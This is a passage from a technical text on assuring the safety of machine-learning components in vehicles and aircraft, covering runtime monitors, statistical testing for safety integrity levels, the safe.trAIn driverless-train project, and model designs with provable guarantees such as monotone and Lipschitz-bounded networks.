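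Cofer found a suitably modest role for a confidence monitor in the taxiing system. The monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, and the system uses the result when deciding whether to resume after a temporary slowdown or halt. If the monitor wrongly accepts an image, the GPS, vision and inertial monitors can still catch the resulting deviation. If it wrongly rejects one, the aircraft has already slowed or stopped and waits longer.

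### Monitors from formal specifications

Engineers can also generate a monitor from a requirement that they have written in a mathematical language. Yang and Wang use signal temporal logic, which describes how measured values may change over time. One of their requirements for a pedestrian detector is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F₍₀,₀.₁₎(conf > 0.8))

G means "always", ∧ means "and", and F with the two numbers means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". Together they mean that whenever an object is less than 30 metres away and the network classifies it as a pedestrian, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. Unlike "detect pedestrians reliably", this requirement leaves no doubt about whether a given recording satisfies it.

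A tool translates the formula into a small program. Each frame supplies a distance, a label and a confidence, and the program stores only as much history as the formula's time limits require. It reports whether the system has broken the rule and by what margin. Before using the program, engineers try to make the system break the rule in simulation by adding sensor faults, fog and glare. They adjust the thresholds if the program raises too many false alarms or misses a real hazard.

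Yang and Wang tested the approach in a driving simulator with YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. The test rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians.

| Result | Ordinary scenarios | Difficult scenarios |
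|---|---|---|
| Failures without any warning from the network | – | 31 |
| Failures that the monitor detected | – | 29 |
| False alarms | 0 | – |

The monitor used less than 0.1 per cent of the network's computing time and under one megabyte of memory. In one scenario, a postbox hid up to 40 per cent of a pedestrian, and the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, the car turned into low sun and the network stopped detecting a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor detected that someone the network had been tracking was suddenly missing.

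A detection rate of 29 out of 31, or 93.5 per cent, is high for such a small program, but it still missed 6.5 per cent of failures. If the model produced one unsafe output every 100 hours, the rate of undetected unsafe outputs would be about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 65 times the upper limit of SIL 1. Because there were only 31 failures, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 21 per cent.

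The false alarm result has similar limits. Yang and Wang calculate that zero alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent per run. If each run lasted a minute, that could still mean about two unnecessary interventions an hour.

The detection rate also overstates the monitor's performance because it counts only failures in which the network's output broke the rule that the monitor checks. That rule applies only to objects the network has classified as pedestrians, so the monitor misses any pedestrian the network never detects. The monitor caught the failure in low sun because the network had detected the pedestrian before the car turned. If the pedestrian had stepped into view during the glare, there would have been no earlier detection to compare with.

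In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule for pedestrians did not apply. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose an additional rule that the network must not label an object a statue if it is truly a pedestrian. Engineers can check this rule in a simulator, which contains the true identity of every object. A car on the road has no such record, so the rule is useful for testing the network but cannot run as a monitor unless another sensor or perception system supplies that information.

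## How much testing an integrity level demands of an adapted model

Yang and Wang's monitor missed 2 of 31 failures, and a test that small cannot rule out a true miss rate of 20 per cent. Teams on the adaptation route have the same problem with the network itself, because they cannot find its systematic failures by reading it and have to look for them in tests. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), the inspection company TÜV Rheinland's final report on a driverless train project, calls this a particular challenge because the safety case depends more heavily on tests, even though no set of tests can cover every situation.

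The integrity level determines how many tests a team needs, but the team first has to translate the network's errors into dangerous failures.

### From wrong images to dangerous failures

A network that processes 10 images a second with 99 per cent accuracy gets about 360 of 36,000 images wrong every hour. SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, but the two figures measure different things, because errors come in clusters and most harm nobody.

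As with the motor controller's estimates, it matters whether the errors are scattered or consecutive. On the warehouse truck, the 360 wrong images could be isolated errors of a tenth of a second each, which would hardly affect the truck, or they could come from the network failing to detect one person in a dark coat for 36 seconds.

To get from images to dangerous failures, engineers estimate how many wrong images belong to one episode and how many episodes could injure someone. The following figures are invented:

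| Step | Assumption | Number per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong images | 1% of 36,000 | 360 |
| Separate episodes | 30 wrong images each, on average | 12 |
| Episodes in which the network misses a person | 1 in 4 | 3 |
| Missed person is in the truck's path, for too long to stop in time | 1 in 50 | 0.06 |

The result is one dangerous failure about every 17 hours, a rate 60,000 times the upper limit for SIL 2. To meet that limit with the other assumptions unchanged, the network could get only one image in 6 million wrong. Those assumptions might change, since retraining could remove the short lapses and leave the long ones. The last assumption depends as much on the warehouse as on the network, so the same model can have a different failure rate at another site.

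Safety engineers prefer recall to accuracy because accuracy can stay high even when a network misses every member of a rare group, such as wheelchair users. Recall is the proportion of people present that the network detects.

### How many tests without a failure

Suppose a model fails in each trial with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show that a model is better than a given limit, the team chooses *n* so that a model exactly at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

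(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The team therefore needs

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

trials without a failure to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below *p*. The same rule works for hours of operation if *p* is a failure rate per hour. Applied to the upper limit of each SIL, it gives:

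| Level | Rate to stay below, per hour | Hours without a failure | Probability to stay below, per demand | Demands without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10⁻¹ | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 10⁻² | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10⁻³ | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 |

One truck would need 342 years of continuous operation to collect 3 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each running 20 hours a day, would collect them in 150 days but would need about four years to collect enough hours for SIL 3.

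A model that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail such a test. With 299 demands and a limit of 1 per cent, a model whose true failure probability is 0.5 per cent passes only 22 per cent of the time, and one at 0.1 per cent passes 74 per cent of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a team therefore needs a model that fails about a tenth as often as the limit allows.

The test can continue after a failure, but it must be longer. With one failure, the team needs about 470 demands to support the same 1 per cent claim, and with two it needs about 630. The team should decide before the test how many demands and failures it will accept. If it continues after each failure until the results support the claim, it gives a bad model several chances to pass.

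The truck cannot use the demand column, although its targets look far easier to meet. Counting demands reduces the testing needed only if demands are rare. Suppose people cross the truck's path 50 times an hour. To stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the protective stop may fail in at most one crossing in 50 million. By the 3/*p* rule, the team would need 150 million crossings without a failure, which takes 3 million hours.

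### A driverless train with a 1 per cent target

A regional train may run for a year without meeting a dangerous obstacle, so demands on its obstacle detection are rare. The German project safe.trAIn used this low demand rate to set a target for learned perception. Sixteen partners, led by Siemens and including three TÜV inspection organisations, worked from January 2022 to March 2025 on replacing the driver's view of the track. The system had to detect people on the track for their own safety, and large obstacles such as fallen trees and cars for the safety of the passengers.

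The overall aim of *safe.trAIn* was a system as good as a driver (Zeller, 2025). In Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain that the partners derived a target probability of failure on demand of 1 per cent from a risk analysis with event trees. The report equates this target with SIL 2, but 1 per cent is the upper limit of SIL 2, so a system exactly at the target would have no margin.

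If 500 trains each meet one dangerous obstacle a year, a system that misses one per cent of them will miss five a year. The argument for accepting this is that human drivers miss some obstacles too, so the case for the target depends on how good the evidence about drivers is.

The partners calculate the failure probability from recall:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall

This works only if each item in the recall figure is one demand. Suppose the train approaches a person for 20 seconds and takes 200 images. If the network misses the person in the first 20 images and detects them in the rest, recall per image is only 90 per cent, but the train may still have time to stop. If the network instead misses 1 person in 50 in all 200 images of their approach, recall per image can be 98 per cent, but the train hits that person.

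The system also has to detect people early enough for the train to stop. A train travelling at 100 kilometres per hour that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 386 metres to stop. If the system first detects someone at 200 metres, the train cannot stop in time, but the detection still counts as a success if the team only counts detected people. Zeller therefore wants the team to judge hits and misses against the definition of the safety function and to evaluate recall over a set of scenarios.

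Recall does not account for false alarms, so a train that brakes all the time has perfect recall. The partners also measured precision, the proportion of reported obstacles that are real.

### What counts as a trial

The 3/*p* rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the conditions of real use, and that the model stays the same.

Successive images of the same person are not independent trials, and 299 runs towards the same dummy on the same siding mostly are not either. Because the network is frozen, nearly identical runs tend to give the same result. The randomness in the test therefore has to come from the choice of situations.

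For the same reason, periodic testing does not help. Engineers test a relay every few months because it may have stuck since the last test, but a network that passed in January will give the same answers in June. Röhrig considers arguments based on periodic proof tests unsuitable for the train because its failures are mainly systematic.

The situations must also occur in the test about as often as in operation. Suppose a tenth of all obstacles appear at night and the network misses 20 per cent of those. Its overall failure probability is then at least 2 per cent, twice the limit. A team that collects all 299 demands in daylight could easily see no failures. The links that ISO/PAS 8800 requires between safety requirements and data requirements can reveal this gap, but only if a requirement covers darkness.

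The test also needs a right answer for each trial. If the people who label the images overlook the same dark figures as the network, the test does not count those misses as errors. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 people, the network misses 15 of them, and the labellers overlook 10 of those 15. The test then shows 5 misses among 990 people, or 0.5 per cent, when the true rate is 1.5 per cent. The system appears to meet the 1 per cent target but does not. Meller and colleagues describe a labelling process with both manual and automatic checks, which reduces such errors but cannot find a figure that both kinds of check miss.

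If the team retrains the model after a failure, the earlier trials no longer count automatically, because they tested a different model.

### Narrowing the operating conditions

A narrower operational design domain makes it easier to collect a representative sample. A train that runs only by day on one fenced line meets fewer kinds of situation than one that runs everywhere. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes a classification of railway operating conditions, such as weather and infrastructure, that the institute developed in the project. The classification became the specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004. A team can use such a list to check whether its tests include every condition the train may meet.

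However, narrowing the domain doesn't change the 3/*p* rule. The team still needs 299 demands to support a limit of 1 per cent, even if the train runs on only one line. It can reduce that number only if the narrower domain justifies a less strict limit.

A fence can reduce the testing required by making obstacles rarer. Suppose the operator can tolerate one accident in 10,000 years per train, and an obstacle appears once in ten years. The system may then fail on one demand in 1,000, and the team needs 2,995 demands without a failure. If a fence reduces obstacles to one in 100 years, the system may fail on one demand in 100, and 299 demands without a failure are enough.

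The calculation assumes that the fence stays intact and the train stays within its permitted conditions. If those conditions exclude fog, something has to detect fog and stop or slow the train, and that detection becomes part of the safety function. The obstacles that get past the fence may also differ from those it keeps out. For example, a tree can fall across a fence that would stop a person, so the team has to adjust its test sample as well as the demand rate.

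### Scenario-based simulation

A train that meets one dangerous obstacle a year would need 299 years to collect 299 demands. Engineers can instead create the demands on a test track or in simulation. Meller and colleagues describe a method from the car industry for specifying scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a person stands on the track in rain". A logical scenario gives ranges for the variables, such as a distance of 100 to 600 metres and rainfall of 0 to 10 millimetres per hour. A concrete scenario uses one value from each range, and a computer can then run it.

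Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail sector's digitalisation programme, gives the example of a car parked on a level crossing. The system has to identify the objects in the train's path and respond with its headlights, horn and service brake. If the distance is too short for the service brake, it has to use the emergency brake. Engineers can repeat this scenario with different distances and speeds without endangering anyone.

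Rare and difficult scenarios are the most informative, so teams usually test them more often than they occur. To estimate the failure probability in operation, the team then has to weight each result by how often the scenario really happens. In an invented example:

| Scenario | Share of demands | Missed in tests | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18% |
| Night | 9% | 3% | 0.27% |
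| Fog | 1% | 40% | 0.40% |
| Total | 100% | – | 0.85% |

The total is below 1 per cent, so the system seems to pass. But if fog accounts for 2 per cent of demands and daytime for 89 per cent, the total rises to about 1.25 per cent and the system fails, even though the network is unchanged. The result depends on how many demands occur in fog, and each miss rate in the table is an estimate from a limited number of tests.

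The weighted total also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of, and it assumes that the network makes the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones. Synthetic fog may be easier to see through than real fog, or the network may react to an artefact of the graphics software. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) note in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that there are ways to measure the gap between simulation and reality, but they know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates its absence. The safe.trAIn partners could not demonstrate its absence either.

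A team can at least run some scenarios both on a track and in simulation and compare the misses one by one. Equal miss rates are not enough, since the network could miss different people on the track than in simulation. Even a good match is evidence for trusting the simulator only in the kinds of scenario the team compared.

### Counting earlier evidence

A team usually has some evidence about its model before testing begins, and Bayesian statistics lets it combine that evidence with new results. The team describes its initial belief about the failure probability as a distribution, called the prior, and updates it after each trial.

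The simplest prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the true value is above *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹. With this prior, the team needs 298 trials instead of 299 for a limit of 1 per cent.

A stronger prior reduces the required testing further. Suppose the team has already tested the same model on another line and seen no failures in 200 demands. If it gives those demands full weight, it needs only 98 more. If the assessor thinks the other line is only half as informative, the 200 demands count as 100 and the team needs 198 more.

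The calculation is simple, but the assessor has to judge how much weight the earlier evidence deserves. Two hundred demands from a similar line might deserve full weight, and 200 simulated ones very little. If the prior alone almost meets the limit, the new tests hardly affect the result, so the assessor should check what the result would be with a weaker prior. The earlier evidence must also concern the same kind of failure. A good record on flat open track is weak evidence about tunnels, however many demands it contains. A mathematical proof over all inputs would be much stronger evidence, but it requires a property that engineers can prove.

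### Architecture and test field of safe.trAIn

A team can also try to reach the target by combining several imperfect detectors. The safe.trAIn architecture combines cameras with laser scanners and uses detectors both with and without AI. One network finds the track in the camera image so the system can determine whether an object is in the train's path. Another assigns every pixel to a type of object and picks out individual people. Siemens Mobility also built a person detector with only three layers, which is easier to explain. Its detector for large obstacles is based on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on broad data.

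Other software then fuses the detections over time into one model of the surroundings. It can report an obstacle when even one sensor detects it, which reduces misses, or only when several sensors agree, which reduces false alarms. Meller and colleagues combine the two rules to balance safety and availability, and two monitors check the result.

Shared errors limit the gain, as they do in an ASIL decomposition. If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of obstacles and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the pair misses about 4 per cent under the approximation by Gottschalk and colleagues, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. The team therefore has to test the whole system on at least 299 demands or produce separate evidence about shared errors.

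The partners tested the system in a "virtual test field", which automatically loads test data, runs the perception system, calculates the metrics and passes the results to the safety case. The real data came from a freight railway's site in Berlin-Spandau, where a vehicle with sensors drove towards dummy people and cars. Another partner added synthetic data. Whenever engineers change the model or the data, the process is supposed to repeat the tests and update the safety case.

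### The assessor's findings

The first tests showed that the system did not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use. Röhrig gives no recall figure, so a reader cannot tell how far the system was from 1 per cent.

Röhrig also criticises the tests' size, representativeness and statistical significance, as well as the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds. These limits made it hard to infer the error rate in real operation from the tests. Delays in obtaining test data had already forced the partners to extend the project by three months, and the assessment began late. A shortage of data can therefore affect both the training of a model and the team's ability to show that it works.

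The evidence for redundancy was also weak. Röhrig found it unclear whether combining the components improved overall performance. Meller and colleagues present diverse detection paths as a central principle of the architecture, but Röhrig says the project considered such paths and did not specifically implement them. Having several detectors in a prototype does not establish redundancy unless someone shows that they compensate for each other's misses.

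Zeller and Schnitzer organised the safety argument around 22 AI-specific concerns, such as wrong labels and a lack of robustness. For each concern, engineers define checkable requirements and collect evidence that they have dealt with it. The project could not show that it had dealt with four of them: the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliable behaviour in unusual cases, uncertainty, and changes in the data during operation. The first two directly affect the failure probability. If simulation differs from reality or the team overlooks unusual cases, recall can be higher in tests than in operation.

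Some tests revealed dangerous malfunctions that the engineers could not correct without causing unwanted side effects. The partners recorded these in a new section of the safety report, called "Section 2½", which lets an assessor see what remains wrong. The failures still count, so the team cannot remove them from the test set and then claim a test without failures.

Siemens Mobility's account is more favourable. According to Meller and colleagues, the assessment found the validation approach and general procedure plausible, with the caveat that the system was still a prototype. Röhrig also considers the basic method promising if applied more comprehensively and precisely. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because approving the method does not imply that the detector is safe. The project produced a usable plan for a safety case, but its detector did not yet meet its target.

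### Evidence from trains and robotaxis in service

A railway can collect real demands before it gives the system control. Zeller and Schnitzer mention shadow mode, in which the AI runs during normal operation while a human drives. If each train meets one dangerous obstacle a year, 300 trains could provide about 300 demands in that time, enough for the 1 per cent target if the system misses none. This would remove the problem of synthetic images. But the railway must record every obstacle, including any that both the driver and the AI overlooked. Near misses that nobody noticed would be missing from the total, and they are more likely than other cases to be failures of the AI.

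Once vehicles drive without a human, operators can count crashes directly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. For a fair comparison, the human drivers should use similar roads in the same cities, and both counts should include the same kinds of crash. Minor human crashes often go unreported, while robotaxis record nearly everything, so comparisons of serious crashes are usually more reliable.

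Serious crashes are also rare, which makes the results less precise. In an invented example, a fleet drives 100 million kilometres and has 4 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 20, so its rate is 80 per cent lower. But with only 4 crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 49 to 95 per cent, even if the human rate is known exactly. Fatal crashes require even more distance. If human drivers have one per 100 million kilometres, then under the 3/*p* rule the fleet would need to drive 300 million kilometres without one to show that it does better.

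The result in the example would be strong evidence that the fleet has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It covers real roads and weather, and nobody had to guess how often each scenario occurs. But it would not establish an integrity level. At an average of 30 kilometres per hour, the fleet drove for about 3.3 million hours, so its rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ serious crashes per hour, compared with 6 × 10⁻⁶ for human drivers. If these were failure rates of a safety function, both would fall within the range for SIL 1.

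Crash counts do not measure how often a safety function fails. Another driver may have caused some of the crashes, and the perception software may have failed many times when nobody was in the way. The counts do not show which function failed or whether a monitor prevented harm. An integrity level also requires evidence about the architecture and the development process, which driving more kilometres cannot replace.

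The fleet's software probably also changed during those 100 million kilometres, so the latest version may have driven only a small part of the distance. An operator can argue that each version was at least as good as the previous one, but it needs other tests to support this. It also needs other evidence to justify the first driverless kilometre, because the comparison with human drivers becomes informative only after tens of millions of kilometres.

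## Designing a model so that its guarantees are built in

Meeting an integrity level can require millions of hours of testing, because each test covers only the situation that occurs in it. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, so engineers who build AI for safety-critical use from the start write the safety requirement as a mathematical property before they choose a model.

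### From a requirement to a property

A runway overrun warning system has to estimate how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. Manufacturers have detailed physical models for this, but the models usually need too much memory and computing time to run on board (Ducoffe, 2022, *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*). Researchers at Airbus therefore train a small neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the physical model, called the reference.

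If the surrogate's estimate is too long, the crew may get an unnecessary warning. If it is too short, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. Ducoffe treats the requirement as "never under-estimate", which in symbols is

N(x) ≥ f(x) for every x in D

Here x stands for the inputs, such as the aircraft's speed, N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the reference's answer and D is the set of inputs that can occur in operation. To write this line, the engineers had to decide which inputs to cover, which errors are dangerous and what the right answer is. Nobody can supply f for a camera that has to recognise people.

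Other properties concern only the network. For example, a higher speed should never produce a shorter braking distance, and a small sensor error should never produce a large change in the answer. Engineers can build properties like these into a model's structure. Structure alone cannot guarantee that N(x) ≥ f(x), because it contains no information about brakes, so engineers must also compare the network with the reference.

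| Design | What it guarantees | How | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or other readable model | Engineers can check every rule against the requirement | Few inputs and explicit thresholds | Does not work on raw images |
| Monotone network | Raising an input never lowers the answer | No negative weights | Cannot represent some functions |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | An input error has a limited effect | A cap on how much each layer amplifies changes | Lower accuracy |
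| Projecting output layer | The answer is always in an allowed set | The layer replaces a forbidden answer with the nearest allowed one | Can hide signs of trouble |
| Certified training | Provable output limits around many inputs | Training penalises bad worst-case bounds | Lower accuracy, and no guarantee for some inputs |

### Decision trees and other readable models

A decision tree applies a series of tests to its input, such as whether the speed is above 60 metres per second, and ends at a leaf that contains the answer. Each leaf covers a block of inputs, so engineers can prove a property of the whole tree by checking every leaf.

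Suppose an aircraft brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so its braking distance in metres is the square of its speed divided by 6. A decision-tree leaf for speeds between 60 and 65 metres per second must return at least the distance needed at 65, about 704 metres, even though an aircraft at 60 needs only 600. Leaves that cover narrower speed ranges reduce this excess but make the tree larger. A tree with ten questions on every path has 1,024 leaves, which a short program can check. A random forest is harder to check because its answer depends on the combination of leaves an input reaches across many trees.

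*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, though engineers often assume it must be. This applies particularly to structured data whose inputs have a natural meaning, such as age or speed. The paper's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate.

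Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them. A readable model can therefore end up more accurate than an unreadable one.

A model that needs fewer inputs is less likely to receive a wrong one. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 2 per cent of forms with two entries.

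She does not accept a separate explanation of an unreadable model as a substitute for a readable one. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know when. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network, can be almost identical for different answers. In her example, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute" on the same picture. Such maps may reveal that a network relied on a shortcut, such as the snow behind a bear, but they do not establish that it used the right part of the image in the right way.

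*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This is stricter than the rule of Salay and Czarnecki, who only want developers to justify a less interpretable choice in the safety case. Taken literally, Rudin's rule is close to a ban, since it is very hard to prove that a model does not exist. It is more realistic to require a serious, documented attempt to build an interpretable model.

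The rule is hard to apply to image perception. A decision tree could test whether pixel 412 is brighter than 100, but a reviewer who read that test would learn nothing from it, because the results of many such tests would change if a pedestrian in the image moved slightly to the left. No readable model comes close to deep networks at finding pedestrians in camera images. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, although she believes engineers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy.

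She writes that she has never encountered a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. But the applications she lists are in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the inputs mostly have names and units. Her argument is therefore strong for the truck's laser scanner, motor controller and battery estimator, but it gives much less guidance on the camera. An engineer who doesn't use a readable model for the first three should have to explain why.

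### Monotone networks for braking distance

In a monotone network, raising a chosen input can never lower the output. The simplest way to ensure this is to forbid negative weights and use only activation functions (the non-linear functions after each layer) that never decrease. If the network predicts stopping distance, a higher speed then raises or leaves unchanged every number in the first layer, and the same holds for each later layer through to the output. Engineers first reverse the sign of any input that should shorten the distance, such as brake force.

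If the activation function replaces negative sums with zero, as in many networks, a network without negative weights can only produce curves that get steeper or stay straight, so it cannot represent a quantity that rises and then levels off. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) therefore proposes combining several monotone networks by taking the smallest of their outputs. The combined network is still monotone, and a large enough one can approximate any monotone function.

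Engineers can instead leave the weights unconstrained and only encourage monotonicity during training. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) point out that this does not guarantee that the finished network is monotonic, and that structural restrictions can be too tight or too complicated. They propose training a general network and then proving that it is monotonic.

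Monotonicity extends a comparison of braking distances at a few points to all the points between them. In the example above, the engineers can train the network to output at least 704 metres at a speed of 60. Because the network is monotone, it then outputs at least 704 metres at every speed from 60 to 65, and no aircraft in that range needs more than that. The engineers only have to check the network's outputs at the grid points, which Ducoffe calls majoring points. The argument also requires the reference to be monotone, which is plausible for speed but needs checking for every input.

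The resulting estimates are conservative. Ducoffe reports a root mean square error of 3.3 for an ordinary network and 445.7 for the monotone network trained on majoring points. Most of the larger error is presumably deliberate over-estimation. But if a warning system adds several hundred metres to every landing, it will reject runways that are long enough, and crews will learn to ignore it.

Monotonicity also matters to safety in itself. If the estimate fell as the speed rose, a crew that approached too fast might get a more reassuring estimate than one that approached at the correct speed. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (2024), Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues expect that future regulations may require formal verification of this property. For networks that are not monotone by design, they developed a way to calculate how much of the input space violates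 it.

### Limiting the effect of input errors

The battery estimator's designers could not tell from the size of a sensor error how much it would change the estimate. A Lipschitz bound, named after a nineteenth-century German mathematician, gives a limit in advance. A network has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

|N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

The double bars stand for the distance between the inputs, usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If L = 2, the network's output changes by at most twice as much as its input.

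As an invented example, suppose the battery's temperature reading is wrong by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in all 300 measurements. The distance between the faulty and the correct input is then 0.01 × √300, or about 0.17. With L = 1, the estimated charge could shift by 17 percentage points, which is too much to be useful. With L = 0.1, it could shift by at most 1.7 points. However, a network with a small L also reacts less to real changes, so engineers cannot reduce L indefinitely.

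*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such a network. Each layer has a constant, which is the most it can amplify a change in its input, and the product of these constants is an upper limit for the whole network. For an ordinary network, this product is usually far above the true value. Three layers with constants of 2, 3 and 1.5 give a limit of 9, even if the network never amplifies a change to a real input by more than 2. Designers therefore usually hold every layer to a constant of 1.

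A penalty during training brings the constants close to 1 but does not guarantee it. To enforce an exact limit, engineers can calculate the weights with a formula that produces only permitted values, or use a training algorithm that keeps the weights within the permitted set at every step.

For a network that sorts images into classes, the limit leads to a certified radius, the distance an image can move without changing the answer:

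certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) ÷ (L × √2)

If the two scores are 2.0 and 1.3 and L is 1, the radius is 0.7 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.5. The calculation takes one run of the network, so it is fast enough to use in operation.

A large difference between the scores means little if L is unknown. For one test photograph, Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network with a difference of 10.2, which a change of about 0.07 to the image is enough to reduce to zero. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of 0.24 for the same photograph.

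Standard attention, the mechanism behind transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method excludes it. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older type of image network.

Randomised smoothing avoids the restriction on architecture. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on all of them and takes a majority vote. This works with any finished model, so a team adapting an existing one can use it too. But the guarantee is only probabilistic, and running the network many times per image makes the method hard to use in real time.

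A guarantee also depends on the program that calculates it. A common algorithm estimates a layer's constant from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable flaws in the reference software for one certification method. In one demonstration, the software certified a network on 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than the certificates allowed.

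### Output layers that enforce limits

Engineers can also add a final layer that replaces any forbidden output with the nearest allowed one, an operation called projection. If a motor may produce between 0 and 100 newton metres of torque, the layer changes an output of 130 to 100. This guarantees that the output stays within the limits for every input, however bad the rest of the network is, and a reviewer can check the layer in minutes.

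The allowed set can depend on the situation. If the truck's scanner measures 2 metres of free space and the truck brakes at 1 metre per second squared, its speed must not exceed √(2 × 1 × 2) = 2 metres per second. The layer can enforce that limit on a learned speed controller. This resembles a monitor and shares its weakness, because the layer enforces the wrong limit if the scanner misses someone.

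A projection can destroy information. The motor-control network estimates the sine and cosine of the rotor's angle, whose squares must add up to one. A layer can guarantee this by dividing both outputs by the square root of the sum of their squares. After this projection, outputs of 0.7 and 0.7 give an angle of 45 degrees, but so do 0.05 and 0.05, which may mean that the network has hardly recognised anything. Any monitor that checks the sum of the squares should therefore read the outputs before the projection.

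A projection layer cannot force the predicted braking distance to be at least f(x), because the on-board computer does not have f. Ducoffe instead describes adding a constant to every prediction, just large enough that the network does not underestimate the distance for any sample in a separate set.

With ordinary training and no shift, the network under-estimated the distance on about 55 per cent of the test samples, as expected if errors in both directions count equally. After the shift, the measured rate fell to at most 1 in 100,000. The mean squared error rose from about 5 to between 94 and 142, depending on the training method, and was lowest for a method that accounted for the later shift during training.

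This guarantee is statistical and applies to inputs drawn at random from the same source as the samples. Ducoffe calculates that the true rate of under-estimation is at most 4 in 10,000, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the calculation is misleading. If heavy, fast landings make up 1 per cent of the samples and the network under-estimates 1 in 100 of them, they add only 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. The network then passes, even though a pilot who makes only heavy, fast landings faces a rate of 1 in 100.

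### Certified training

A network can have a property that nobody manages to prove because the method of proof is too crude. In certified training, engineers include the method of proof in the training process so that the resulting network's properties are easy to prove.

The usual method is interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every number the network computes, layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent leading methods of certified training.

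A small network shows how it works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₂ − h₁

Suppose both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.2 |
| h₂ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| y | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 1.2 − 0 = 1.2 |

The true range of y is 0.8 to 1.2. The program gets 0.6 by combining the lowest h₂ with the highest h₁. But h₂ is lowest when both inputs are 0.9, and h₁ is highest when x₁ is 1.1 and x₂ is 0.9. Since x₁ cannot have both values at once, y never reaches 0.6. Interval arithmetic ignores this connection between h₁ and h₂, and the error grows as ranges pass through more layers. If the requirement is that y stay above 0.65, interval arithmetic cannot prove that the network meets it, even though it does.

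Training can tighten the bounds by changing the weights. Suppose the last step is y = h₂ − w × h₁, where w is a weight that training may adjust. The provable minimum is then 0.8 − 0.2w, while the true minimum remains 0.8 for all three weights below.

| Weight w | Provable minimum of y | Answer at x₁ = 1.1, x₂ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

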